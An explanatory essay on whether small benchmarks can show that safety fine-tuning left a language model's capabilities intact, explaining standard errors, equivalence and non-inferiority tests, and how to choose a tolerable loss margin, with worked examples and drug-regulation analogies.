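# Showing on small benchmarks that fine-tuning did not reduce a model's capabilities

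## The claim of no capability loss and the argument behind it

Developers of language models often train a finished model further, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests, and then report that the extra training did not make it less capable. Their evidence is usually a pair of scores on a standard test. For example, a research group might train a model to be safer and test it before and after on the same 100 questions. The model answers 71 correctly before the training and 69 after, and the group writes in its paper that the method preserved the model's capabilities. That may well be true, but the two scores alone are not enough to establish it. The other evidence needed depends partly on statistics and partly on what the questions measure.

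*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. *Safety training* is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended. According to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a developer usually first trains the model on a very large body of text, which gives it broad abilities, and then fine-tunes it on example answers to imitate, judgements about which of two answers is better, or both. Fine-tuning changes the same weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) that the model uses for algebra and programming. Safety training can therefore damage other abilities, though Sun and colleagues think this interference accounts for only part of the damage. A *capability regression* is the loss, through fine-tuning, of something the model could do before.

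A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a rule for scoring them. Items here are usually scored right or wrong, and *accuracy* is the share that the model gets right. In the example, accuracy was 71 per cent before fine-tuning and 69 per cent after. A *small benchmark* has between about thirty and a few hundred items.

### Why developers need the claim

The capability that a model loses through safety training is called its *alignment tax*, or safety tax. According to Wiktionary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) then applied it to benchmark scores in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. When they gave their coding models a long prompt of example conversations, the smaller models wrote worse programs and the two largest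 wrote better ones. One of their two programming tests, HumanEval, has 164 items, so small benchmarks have been part of this literature from the start.

A few months later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on human judgements of its answers lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing some of the original kind of training text back into the fine-tuning reversed much of this loss, or "alignment tax", though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. They were concerned that developers may not adopt a safety method with a high tax, and that a high tax gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable and less safe. Anyone who proposes a safety method thus has to show that it makes the model safer and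 largely preserves its capabilities.

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's capabilities. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on a set of short refusals, and its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. A loss that large is obvious without statistics, but losses of a few points are harder to detect, and they are also the ones a developer is most likely to describe as no loss.

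Sun and colleagues define the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it, which is two points in the example. That difference describes performance on one test, but the group's paper made a claim about the model's capabilities.

### How small the benchmarks are

Some of the best-known tests of language models are very short. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, has 15 questions on its main date and 15 on its alternate date, so each year yields 30 items. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a common version of the 2023 AMC, an easier contest in the same series, has 40. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. They were written by hand because the models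 in the paper had already trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many existing problems. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items.

MATH-500 has 500 problems, a somewhat accidental size. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used 4,500 problems from the test portion of an older collection, MATH, as extra training data and kept a random 500 for testing.

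Larger benchmarks exist, such as GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines. Researchers still use small ones, partly because hard questions require expensive experts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that many models have largely saturated the big, relatively easy benchmarks, and that researchers have turned to specialised ones with high-quality labels and far fewer items. They cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that the reviewing for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, costs about $566,000, or some $430 a task, based on 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five reviews per task and nearly two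 hours per review. The estimate is rough and leaves out the time that experts spent writing the tasks.

Agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a long task with tools such as a command line, are also expensive to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks and allows up to three hours per attempt. Making such a task by hand requires a plausible project, a solution that runs reproducibly, hidden tests and a grader, so the team built 30 of them from existing scientific and engineering software instead. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, essentially completed only 37 of the 77 tasks.

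The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for a run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with single tasks costing from 8 cents to $32. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of a related multimodal benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. At the top of the range, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one run of MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, at roughly $5,500, and one run of PaperBench, in which a model must replicate 20 research papers, at about $9,500. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning takes two runs, or ten if each version is run five times.

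### How far chance can move a score

On AIME one question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that slips on a single extra question appears to have lost more than the model in the example did. To judge such movements, statisticians treat the items as a sample. The people who wrote the benchmark could have written 30 other questions of the same kind and difficulty, and the same model would have scored somewhat differently on them. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy *p* on *N* items, Bowyer and colleagues give the usual formula:

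standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *N* )

If a model gets 70 per cent of the AIME's 30 items right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) = √(0.70 × 0.30/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. For the same accuracy on GPQA Diamond's 198 items, the standard error is 3.3 points. Because *N* is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The usual 95 per cent *confidence interval* is the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many new sets of questions and computed the interval for each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy, which is the share of all questions of that kind it would get right. For the model that scored 70 per cent on AIME, the interval runs from 54 to 86 per cent.

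| Benchmark | Items | Value of one item (points) | Standard error at 70% accuracy (points) | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 54 to 86 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 56 to 84 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 63 to 77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 64 to 76 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 66 to 74 |

These ranges are, if anything, too narrow for the shortest tests, since Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the simple formula understates uncertainty when a test has few items. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs.

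The *p-value* is the probability of a gap between two models' scores at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally accurate. For scores of 71 and 69 out of 100, it is about 0.76 if we treat the scores as coming from separate sets of questions. This means equally accurate models would differ by two points or more about three times in four. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two models are equally accurate.

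### The five premises

The step from "71 before, 69 after" to "the method preserved the model's capabilities" is an argument, and it has more premises than its authors usually write down:

1. The two scores are close.
2. The data exclude a loss larger than the people relying on the model would tolerate.
3. Other sampled answers and another training run would have given the same result.
4. The test could have shown a loss.
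5. The scores stand for the capabilities that the claim names.

The claim needs all five. If one is missing, the model may still be as capable as before, but nobody has shown that it is. Published reports often show only that the scores are close. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that evaluations of reasoning models frequently rest on a single run, and cost is part of the reason. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, ran each model once. It followed an earlier benchmark, which attributed its single runs to expense and to the expectation that a score over more than 300 tasks would vary little. That expectation is much harder to defend for a benchmark of 30 tasks.

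Subtracting one score from the other shows how close the original and fine-tuned models' results are, provided the group tested both with the same prompts and settings. Ruling out a loss is harder, because the real drop can be larger than the observed one. With 100 items and scores of 71 and 69, for example, a true loss of ten points would still fit the results. Researchers also have to decide, before looking at the scores, how large a loss would still count as unimportant. This figure is called the *margin*, and statisticians use tests of equivalence and non-inferiority to show that a loss is smaller than it.

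The premise about repetition concerns two sources of randomness. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same *checkpoint* (one particular set of trained weights) may get 69 items right in one test and 72 in the next. Training is also partly random, so repeating the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different checkpoint, which may have lost more or less capability. A developer who is about to release one checkpoint perhaps doesn't need to know about the others, but a researcher who recommends the method does, because other people will have to train their own.

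Even a precise and repeatable score may stay the same when the underlying ability changes. If the test questions were in the model's training data, it may still recall the answers after losing the ability to work them out. Very easy questions are nearly as uninformative, because a weakened model still gets them right. This problem affects the benchmarks in the table. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated. An unchanged score on such a test is weak evidence that the model's ability is unchanged.

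A single benchmark also tests only some of what the word "capabilities" covers. Xie and colleagues report a real case much like the invented one. To limit the damage from their refusal data, they had the model rephrase the training answers in its own words before they fine-tuned it on them. The resulting model scored 37.9 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 39.9 before the safety training, a difference of about four questions. But the same model fell from 81.4 to 65.6 per cent on MATH-500 and from 81.0 to 71.1 on GSM8K. If they had run only GPQA Diamond, they could have reported that reasoning ability was nearly intact.

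## No significant difference versus no important loss

On a small benchmark, a significance test often finds no evidence of a difference even when the model has lost a good deal of capability. The group with scores of 71 and 69 could run such a test, get a p-value well above 0.05, and report "no significant change in capabilities". Readers tend to take this as support for the second premise, that the data exclude any loss larger than the model's users would tolerate, but a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that.

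### Accepting the null hypothesis

A significance test begins with a *null hypothesis*, in this case that the original and fine-tuned models are equally accurate. If the observed gap would be surprising under that hypothesis, the researcher rejects it and concludes that the models differ. Otherwise, the researcher merely lacks grounds to reject it. There may be no loss, or there may be one that the benchmark had too few items to reveal.

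A test with low *power*, meaning a low probability of detecting a real difference, will often miss a real loss. Medical researchers have a long record of ignoring power. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5 per cent chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. At the usual threshold, a test has about the same chance of a significant result when the treatments are identical, so this trial could hardly distinguish a worthwhile difference from none. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 per cent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

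The mistake can do harm. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 per cent. Doctors were slow to appreciate the main drug's value because most of the trials were "negative".

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect". Almost all of them inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), machine-learning claims that two training methods perform equally well often rest on a non-significant difference between two or three runs of each.

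A developer who hopes to report no significant change has a perverse incentive to use a small benchmark, because the smaller the benchmark, the easier that result is to obtain. On a benchmark of five items, a model could answer all five correctly before fine-tuning and none afterwards, and the standard exact test for paired answers would give a p-value of 0.0625. The developer could truthfully write that the change was not significant at the 0.05 level.

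### Reversing the burden of proof

Drug regulators met this problem decades ago. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that patients absorb about as much of it as of the original. If a non-significant difference were enough, a careless trial with a few volunteers would be more likely to succeed than a good one. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, by Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, analysed what is now the standard remedy. In this approach, the null hypothesis is that the two products differ by an important amount, and the company needs data that contradict it.

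The same reversal works for benchmarks. Let *L* be the true loss in accuracy (negative if accuracy rose), and let *m* be the margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the researcher rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | *L* = 0 | Accuracy changed |
| Equivalence | *L* ≤ −*m* or *L* ≥ *m* | Any change, up or down, is smaller than the margin |
| Non-inferiority | *L* ≥ *m* | Any loss is smaller than the margin |

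The usual test of equivalence is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Given an observed loss *d* and its standard error SE, the researcher computes two numbers:

(*m* − *d*) / SE  and  (*m* + *d*) / SE

The first measures how far the observed result lies from an important loss, and the second how far it lies from an equally large gain. If both exceed 1.645, the researcher concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin. (With only a few observations the threshold is somewhat higher.)

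An interval gives the same answer more directly. The researcher computes the 90 per cent confidence interval for the loss, from *d* − 1.645 × SE to *d* + 1.645 × SE, and checks that all of it lies between −*m* and *m*. Using 90 rather than 95 per cent still keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5 per cent or less. The interval leaves 5 per cent outside at each end, each end corresponds to one of the two tests, and both tests must succeed.

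A developer who claims "no regression" needs only half of this test. This is a claim of non-inferiority, meaning that the model did not get worse but may have improved, so only the first of the two numbers matters, or only the end of the interval on the side of a loss. Testing one direction also takes less data. In an example from Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a researcher needs 88 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence, but 70 if only one direction matters. A developer who calls capabilities "unchanged" is making the two-sided claim and needs the full test.

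Neither test can show that the loss is exactly zero. A successful test rules out a loss as large as the margin, but a smaller loss may still exist.

### The 100-item example

If the scores of 71 and 69 came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. But both models answered the same 100 questions, and comparing them question by question usually gives a smaller figure. Suppose that it is 3.46 points, or roughly 3.5. The p-value for the difference is then about 0.56, and the 90 per cent interval for the loss is

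2 ± 1.645 × 3.46 = 2 ± 5.7

or from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 7.7.

Suppose also that the group chose a margin of five points before it ran the benchmark. The two TOST numbers are (5 − 2)/3.46 = 0.87 and (5 + 2)/3.46 = 2.02. The second is above 1.645, so the group can rule out a gain of five points. The first is well below 1.645, so the group can't rule out a loss of five points, even though the loss it measured was not statistically significant.

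The interval extends 5.7 points on either side of the observed loss, which is more than the margin, so no pair of scores could have demonstrated equivalence with this standard error. Lakens warns that small samples can leave an equivalence test with no power for this reason. The fine-tuned model could have passed the one-sided test, but only by answering at least one more question correctly than the original.

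The next table shows how the results of both tests change as the benchmark grows. It assumes that the standard error is 3.46 points at 100 items and shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The figures for 30 items are rough.

| Items | Model lost 5 points: chance of "no significant loss" | Model lost 5 points: chance of passing non-inferiority | Model lost nothing: chance of passing non-inferiority |
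|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 70% | 5% | 42% |
| 200 | 47% | 5% | 65% |
| 500 | 10% | 5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | under 1% | 5% | over 99% |

A developer with a damaged model is more likely to pass the significance test if the benchmark is short, but has the same 5 per cent chance of passing the non-inferiority test at any length. Under the non-inferiority test, a short benchmark mainly hurts developers whose models lost nothing, which gives them a reason to pay for more items.

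### Four possible outcomes

A researcher can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data. Lakens points out that the results can combine in four ways, and two papers from 2026 contain real examples of all four.

Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, studied a way to fine-tune mixture-of-experts models with fewer resources. These models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only some of them for each piece of text. Manzoni compared training small added sets of weights on all the experts with training them on only the most-used quarter, running each recipe with eight random seeds and setting a margin of two points in advance. The study compared two kinds of fine-tuning, and its intervals reflect variation between training runs, but the same reasoning applies to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

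On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, one of the two models (from the Qwen family) scored 0.73 points higher with the cheaper recipe. Results were so consistent across the eight pairs of runs that the 95 per cent interval ran only from 0.53 to 0.93. The difference is clearly significant but well within the two-point margin, and few users would notice it. With the other model, OLMoE, the difference was 0.17 points. This difference was not significant and its interval also fell within the margin, which is what a developer hopes to find when claiming that nothing important changed.

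The other two outcomes appear in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). When Google's Gemma 4 models write long lists, they sometimes get stuck repeating one entry until they run out of space. Instead of fine-tuning the models, the team directly edited a few of their internal components, in one variant a single neuron. As with fine-tuning, the team then had to show that the models could still do everything else.

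To check whether the edits had reduced capabilities, Lazaridis and colleagues ran four edited models on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks that they had not used to choose the edits. All 12 of the 95 per cent intervals for the change in accuracy include zero, but they are wide. For the smallest model, E2B, the intervals extend to losses of 5.7 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, E2B's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 77.4 per cent, with an interval from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6. In their supplement, they acknowledge that these runs "have limited precision" and that intervals based on paired answers would be narrower. In the abstract, they write only "no statistically detectable regressions".

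The same model did get measurably worse at finishing its answers. In a separate test with 96 list-writing attempts, the original E2B ended its answer naturally 90 times and the edited one 81 times, a drop of 9.4 percentage points with an interval from 2.1 to 16.7.

| Significant? | Equivalent? | Case | Change and 95% interval (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Manzoni, OLMoE on HellaSwag | Gain of 0.17 (loss of 0.71 to gain of 1.05) | 2 |
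| Yes | Yes | Manzoni, Qwen on HellaSwag | Gain of 0.73 (gain of 0.53 to gain of 0.93) | 2 |
| Yes | No | Lazaridis and colleagues, E2B, natural endings | Loss of 9.4 (loss of 16.7 to loss of 2.1) | 5 |
| No | No | Lazaridis and colleagues, E2B on BoolQ | Loss of 3.4 (loss of 8.4 to gain of 1.6) | 5 |

Lazaridis and colleagues declared no margin, so the five points in the last two rows are only an illustration.

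Researchers misreport the outcome in the last row most often, and the 100-item example belongs in that row. Lakens's chapter recommends calling this result "inconclusive". Even after a successful equivalence test, it advises against vague descriptions such as "similar" or "comparable" and asks researchers to state the range of differences they rejected.

In another result from Manzoni, OLMoE scored 0.30 points higher with the cheaper recipe on Spider, a test of writing database queries, but the runs varied so much that the equivalence test failed at a margin of two points. The published figures imply a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.2, so the test failed only because the cheaper recipe might be more than two points better. Someone who only wanted to know whether it was worse could have concluded that any loss was below two points.

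Qwen's result on Spider was the reverse. It scored 0.93 points lower with the cheaper recipe and passed the equivalence test, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.88 points to a gain of 0.03, so nearly all of it is a loss. The cheaper recipe probably reduced the model's accuracy on this task, and the loss counts as unimportant only if one accepts the two-point margin.

### Whether the test adds anything to the interval

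A sceptic might object that a formal equivalence test only restates the confidence interval in jargon. If a paper reports the interval, readers can already see how large a loss is consistent with the data.

The objection is correct as arithmetic. Knopov and Shvai give a short proof that TOST succeeds exactly when the corresponding interval lies inside the margin, and Lakens tells readers they can use the 90 per cent interval instead of the two p-values. A paper that reports the interval can leave out the test statistics without losing information.

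The margin has to come from outside the interval, and without one there is no standard for the result to meet. If we convert the 12 intervals in the one-neuron paper's benchmark table from 95 to 90 per cent, ten of them exclude a loss of five points, but only two exclude a loss of two points. The data therefore give fairly good support to the claim that the edits lower scores by less than five points, and very little to the claim that they lower them by less than two. The abstract's phrase "no statistically detectable regressions" fits both claims, so a reader can't tell from it which one the data support.

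The margin also has to be set before the results are seen. A researcher who looks at the interval and then picks a margin just beyond its end can always conclude that the loss is unimportant, however large it is, so the 5 per cent limit on false claims no longer holds. Setting the margin in advance seems to be rare. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision to save memory, performs as well as the original. Singh found no claim with a numerical margin declared in advance. The sample is small and covers compression rather than fine-tuning, but claims that fine-tuning did no harm rest on the same form of argument.

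Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the confidence interval together with the margin. This seems the best answer to sceptics, because readers who think the margin too generous can apply a stricter one. Bayesian versions of the same idea replace the confidence interval with a range of probable values for the loss.

### Power calculated after the fact

Researchers who know that a non-significant result may reflect low power sometimes calculate the test's power after the experiment. If the power is high, they argue, the test would have found a difference, so there probably isn't one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended such calculations, and explain why the calculations don't work.

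The most common version is "observed power", in which the researcher assumes that the true difference equals the observed one and computes the chance of a significant result. In the 100-item example, the assumed true loss is two points and the observed power is about 9 per cent. For a given test, observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no new information about the benchmark. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50 per cent, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. An ordinary test of this kind therefore cannot produce the result researchers hope for, a non-significant difference with high observed power. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some other uses of observed effect sizes, but agrees that the calculation is often uninformative for a single test.

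A more sensible-looking version also requires that the test was likely to detect a difference as large as the margin. Drug companies once routinely used this "power approach", declaring two products equivalent if the difference was not significant and the estimated power to detect an important one was at least 80 per cent. Schuirmann showed that this approach can favour less precise data. In one example with a margin of 20 units, a trial with an observed difference of 10 and a standard error of 6 passes. A trial with the same difference and a standard error of 2 fails, because the difference is now significant. TOST correctly fails the first trial and passes the second, since only the second rules out a difference of 20.

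A non-significant result doesn't rule out a loss, even if the test had high power to detect it. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, read here as percentage points, an observed loss of 2 points with a standard error of 1.03 just misses significance. The 95 per cent interval runs up to 4.01, so the data are compatible with a true loss of 4 points. Someone reasoning from power would conclude that a loss of 4 is very unlikely, because the test had a 97 per cent chance of detecting it. Once the results are in, the interval provides all the information that the power calculation was meant to supply.

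A power calculation before an experiment can save a researcher from running one that is very likely to be inconclusive. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two training runs for each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, inside the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed with a p-value of 0.33. They found in simulations that, with runs this variable, the experiment had only about a 3 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence. An 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs of each method, even if the two were exactly equal.

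## How large a loss to tolerate

The group with scores of 71 and 69 failed the non-inferiority test with a margin of five points but would have passed with a margin of eight. The claim of "no regression" therefore depends heavily on the margin, which needs its own justification.

### How drug regulators choose a margin

Drug companies face this problem when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. They compare the new drug with an established one and try to show that it isn't much worse. An international guideline, ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, ties the margin (how much worse the new drug may be) to historical evidence of the established drug's effect. Without that evidence, a new drug that does nothing could pass if the established one barely works.

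The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) splits the choice into two numbers. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug can be relied on to have, and M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would be willing to lose. Before a trial of reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks, the FDA pooled earlier trials of the established drug, streptokinase. Streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95 per cent interval was 2.1. The FDA cautiously used 2.1 as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase of that size in the death rate, and the FDA approved reteplase.

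Developers could copy both steps, with an older model in place of the placebo. But M1 matters less for them, because a drug company needs it to show that its drug works at all, and nobody doubts that a fine-tuned model can still do something. Developers mainly need M2, the judgement about an acceptable loss. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that preserving a fraction of an effect doesn't by itself justify that judgement; someone still has to consider what the lost part means for patients.

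### What a margin could rest on

The nearest equivalent for a language model is harm to users. A company whose model answers 10,000 customer queries a day can calculate that each percentage point of lost accuracy means 100 more wrong answers, and decide how many its staff could catch. This works if the benchmark closely resembles the queries, but benchmarks rarely do. Nobody knows how many points a model would have to lose on AIME before a programmer using it noticed. The European draft describes a similar difficulty with clinical measures whose correlation with other outcomes is weak or unknown.

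A developer could instead base the margin on the model's gain over the previous generation. If the new model scored ten points higher than its predecessor, a margin of five would preserve half of the gain. The FDA's caution about M1 should apply here too, which means using the lower end of the gain's confidence interval. If the ten-point gain has a standard error of four points, the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is about two points, and the margin would be about one. A very large gain can make the margin too wide, since a gain of 40 points would permit a loss of 20. The European draft says that a drug's large effect over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. The gain over the previous generation is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the margin than as a way to calculate it.

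Another option is to tolerate a loss of up to some fraction of the gain that the fine-tuning was meant to bring. It seems reasonable to tolerate a larger loss from safety training that makes a model much safer, and the FDA does allow wider margins for drugs with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. Under the stricter European draft, a company may not widen its margin because of advantages it only assumes when planning the trial. It has to demonstrate them, and regulators then weigh them against the loss. This keeps the benefit and the loss separate, which seems the better rule for language models, because a refusal rate and a mathematics score have no common unit. A developer who gives up four points for a much safer model may have made a good trade, but can't claim "no regression".

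Some researchers derive the margin from the noise in their measurements. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two kinds of probe for reading a model's internal states, sets its margin at twice a tolerance observed in its own data. Applied to benchmarks, this approach permits larger losses on noisier tests. At 70 per cent accuracy, a margin of twice the standard error is about 17 points on AIME's 30 items and about 4 points on the 500 items of MATH-500.

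Noise determines which margins a benchmark can test. In a single run of 30 items, the smallest loss that can appear is one item, or 3.3 points. Under the assumptions of the earlier 100-item example, a fine-tuned model would have to answer about three more of the 30 questions correctly than the original to pass with a margin of two points. If the two models scored the same, the fine-tuned model would pass only with a margin above ten points. According to the European draft, when a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant difference, it is not good practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin", and the company should acknowledge that it can't demonstrate the claim.

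The remaining option is to follow convention, which at least takes the decision away from the person who benefits from it. The FDA reports that antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, and that trials of heart drugs usually require the new drug to preserve half of the existing drug's effect. But the antibiotic margin is so wide because antibiotics work far better than no treatment, and that reason does not apply in other fields. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared subjective ratings of two models on a five-point scale. It defended a margin of 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. If a model gets 70 per cent of a benchmark's right-or-wrong items correct, the standard deviation of an item's score is 46 points, so the same rule would allow a loss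 of 23 points.

### Lost points and added errors

A two-point loss in accuracy doubles the number of errors if the model started at 98 per cent, but raises it by 4 per cent if the model started at 50 per cent.

| Accuracy before | Errors per 100 items, before and after a 2-point loss | Increase in errors | Loss that would raise errors by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2, then 4 | 100% | 0.4 points |
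| 90% | 10, then 12 | 20% | 2 points |
| 70% | 30, then 32 | 7% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50, then 52 | 4% | 10 points |

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) added a vector to models' internal activations to change their behaviour, then checked on 914 tasks whether the models could still use software tools properly. In one comparison, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 89.7 per cent. That is less than three points, but failed tasks rose from 68 to 94, an increase of 38 per cent.

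The FDA moved from absolute to relative margins for drugs like reteplase. Death rates after heart attacks were falling as general care improved, so a drug that prevented the same share of deaths would save fewer lives per hundred patients. A margin fixed in percentage points could have become larger than the established drug's whole effect. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the company had to rule out a death rate 14 per cent higher than with the established treatment, and the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 10 per cent. Similarly, as models improve and make fewer errors on a benchmark, a fixed two-point margin permits a larger proportional increase in errors.

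Relative error is a poor guide when the original model's accuracy is low. A model that drops from 6 to 3 per cent on a very hard benchmark makes only 3 per cent more errors, but it solves half as many questions. For such a benchmark, the developer should limit the share of successes lost. A developer who knows the original model's accuracy can convert either kind of relative margin into percentage points. When accuracy is near 100 per cent, the resulting margin may be too small for a small benchmark to test. At 98 per cent accuracy on 100 questions, a 20 per cent increase in errors is less than half a question.

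### Margins in recent use

Recent margins vary widely. Manzoni allowed a two-point difference between a fine-tuning method that uses less compute and a fuller one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which includes a study of preference training, allowed five points, which it acknowledges is also its threshold for a preference effect.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether presenting logic puzzles in English or Korean changes a model's accuracy, and it allowed a difference of ten percentage points. Choi and colleagues set this margin in advance, based on how they had built the benchmark. They had adjusted the puzzles until a reference model's accuracy came within ten points of a target, such as 75 per cent for the easy ones. All 12 models passed, with differences of up to five points. Four of them had statistically significant differences, of 2.4 to 4.8 points on 900 matched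 pairs of puzzles. Choi and colleagues describe these four as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The margin is reasonable for a claim about the puzzles' difficulty, but it would be far too wide for a claim that fine-tuning did no harm. On the English versions of the same puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8. With 2,400 puzzles, those two models would also pass an ordinary equivalence test with a ten-point margin, although they rank first and third in the paper. With a five-point margin, at least two of the 12 language comparisons would have failed.

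### Why the margin must come first

*PRISM* also contains a margin that was set after Bonás and colleagues had inspected the main outcomes. They had calculated their vectors in two ways, using responses from the original model or from a compressed copy, and the main analysis couldn't establish whether the two worked equally well. A reviewer then suggested a margin of seven points for the difference in their effects on unsafe behaviour, and all five comparisons passed. Bonás and colleagues disclose the timing, call the result exploratory, and state that nobody had independently shown seven points to be negligible.

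This openness lets readers discount the result appropriately. One interval in the main analysis, which used a stricter confidence level, ran from −7.01 to 3.15 points, and a reader can't know whether the reviewer would have suggested seven points regardless of the data. The FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority as sufficient if the margin had not been set when the results came in. The European draft strongly discourages setting the margin late because it is hard to show convincingly that the data didn't influence the choice.

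Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin that each result would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the figures "exclusion bounds" rather than evidence of equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after seeing the data, using e-values, an alternative to p-values. Such methods can control the error rate, but they can't show whether a loss as large as the margin matters.

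A limit set in advance also has to apply to the true loss, which can be larger than the observed loss. When Bonás and colleagues chose how strongly to steer each model, they rejected any setting that lowered tool-use accuracy by more than five points on 86 tasks. This rule uses only the observed loss, so a setting with a true loss of exactly five points would still pass about half the time. They acknowledge that passing this check does not establish non-inferiority.

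### Small losses that add up

Developers often fine-tune a model repeatedly. If they compare each version only with the one before it and allow a loss of two percentage points each time, a model could fall from 71 per cent to just over 51 in ten rounds without ever exceeding the margin. Losses that close to the margin would be unlikely to pass ten tests in a row, but losses of one point each could easily pass on a large benchmark, and after ten rounds they would total ten points.

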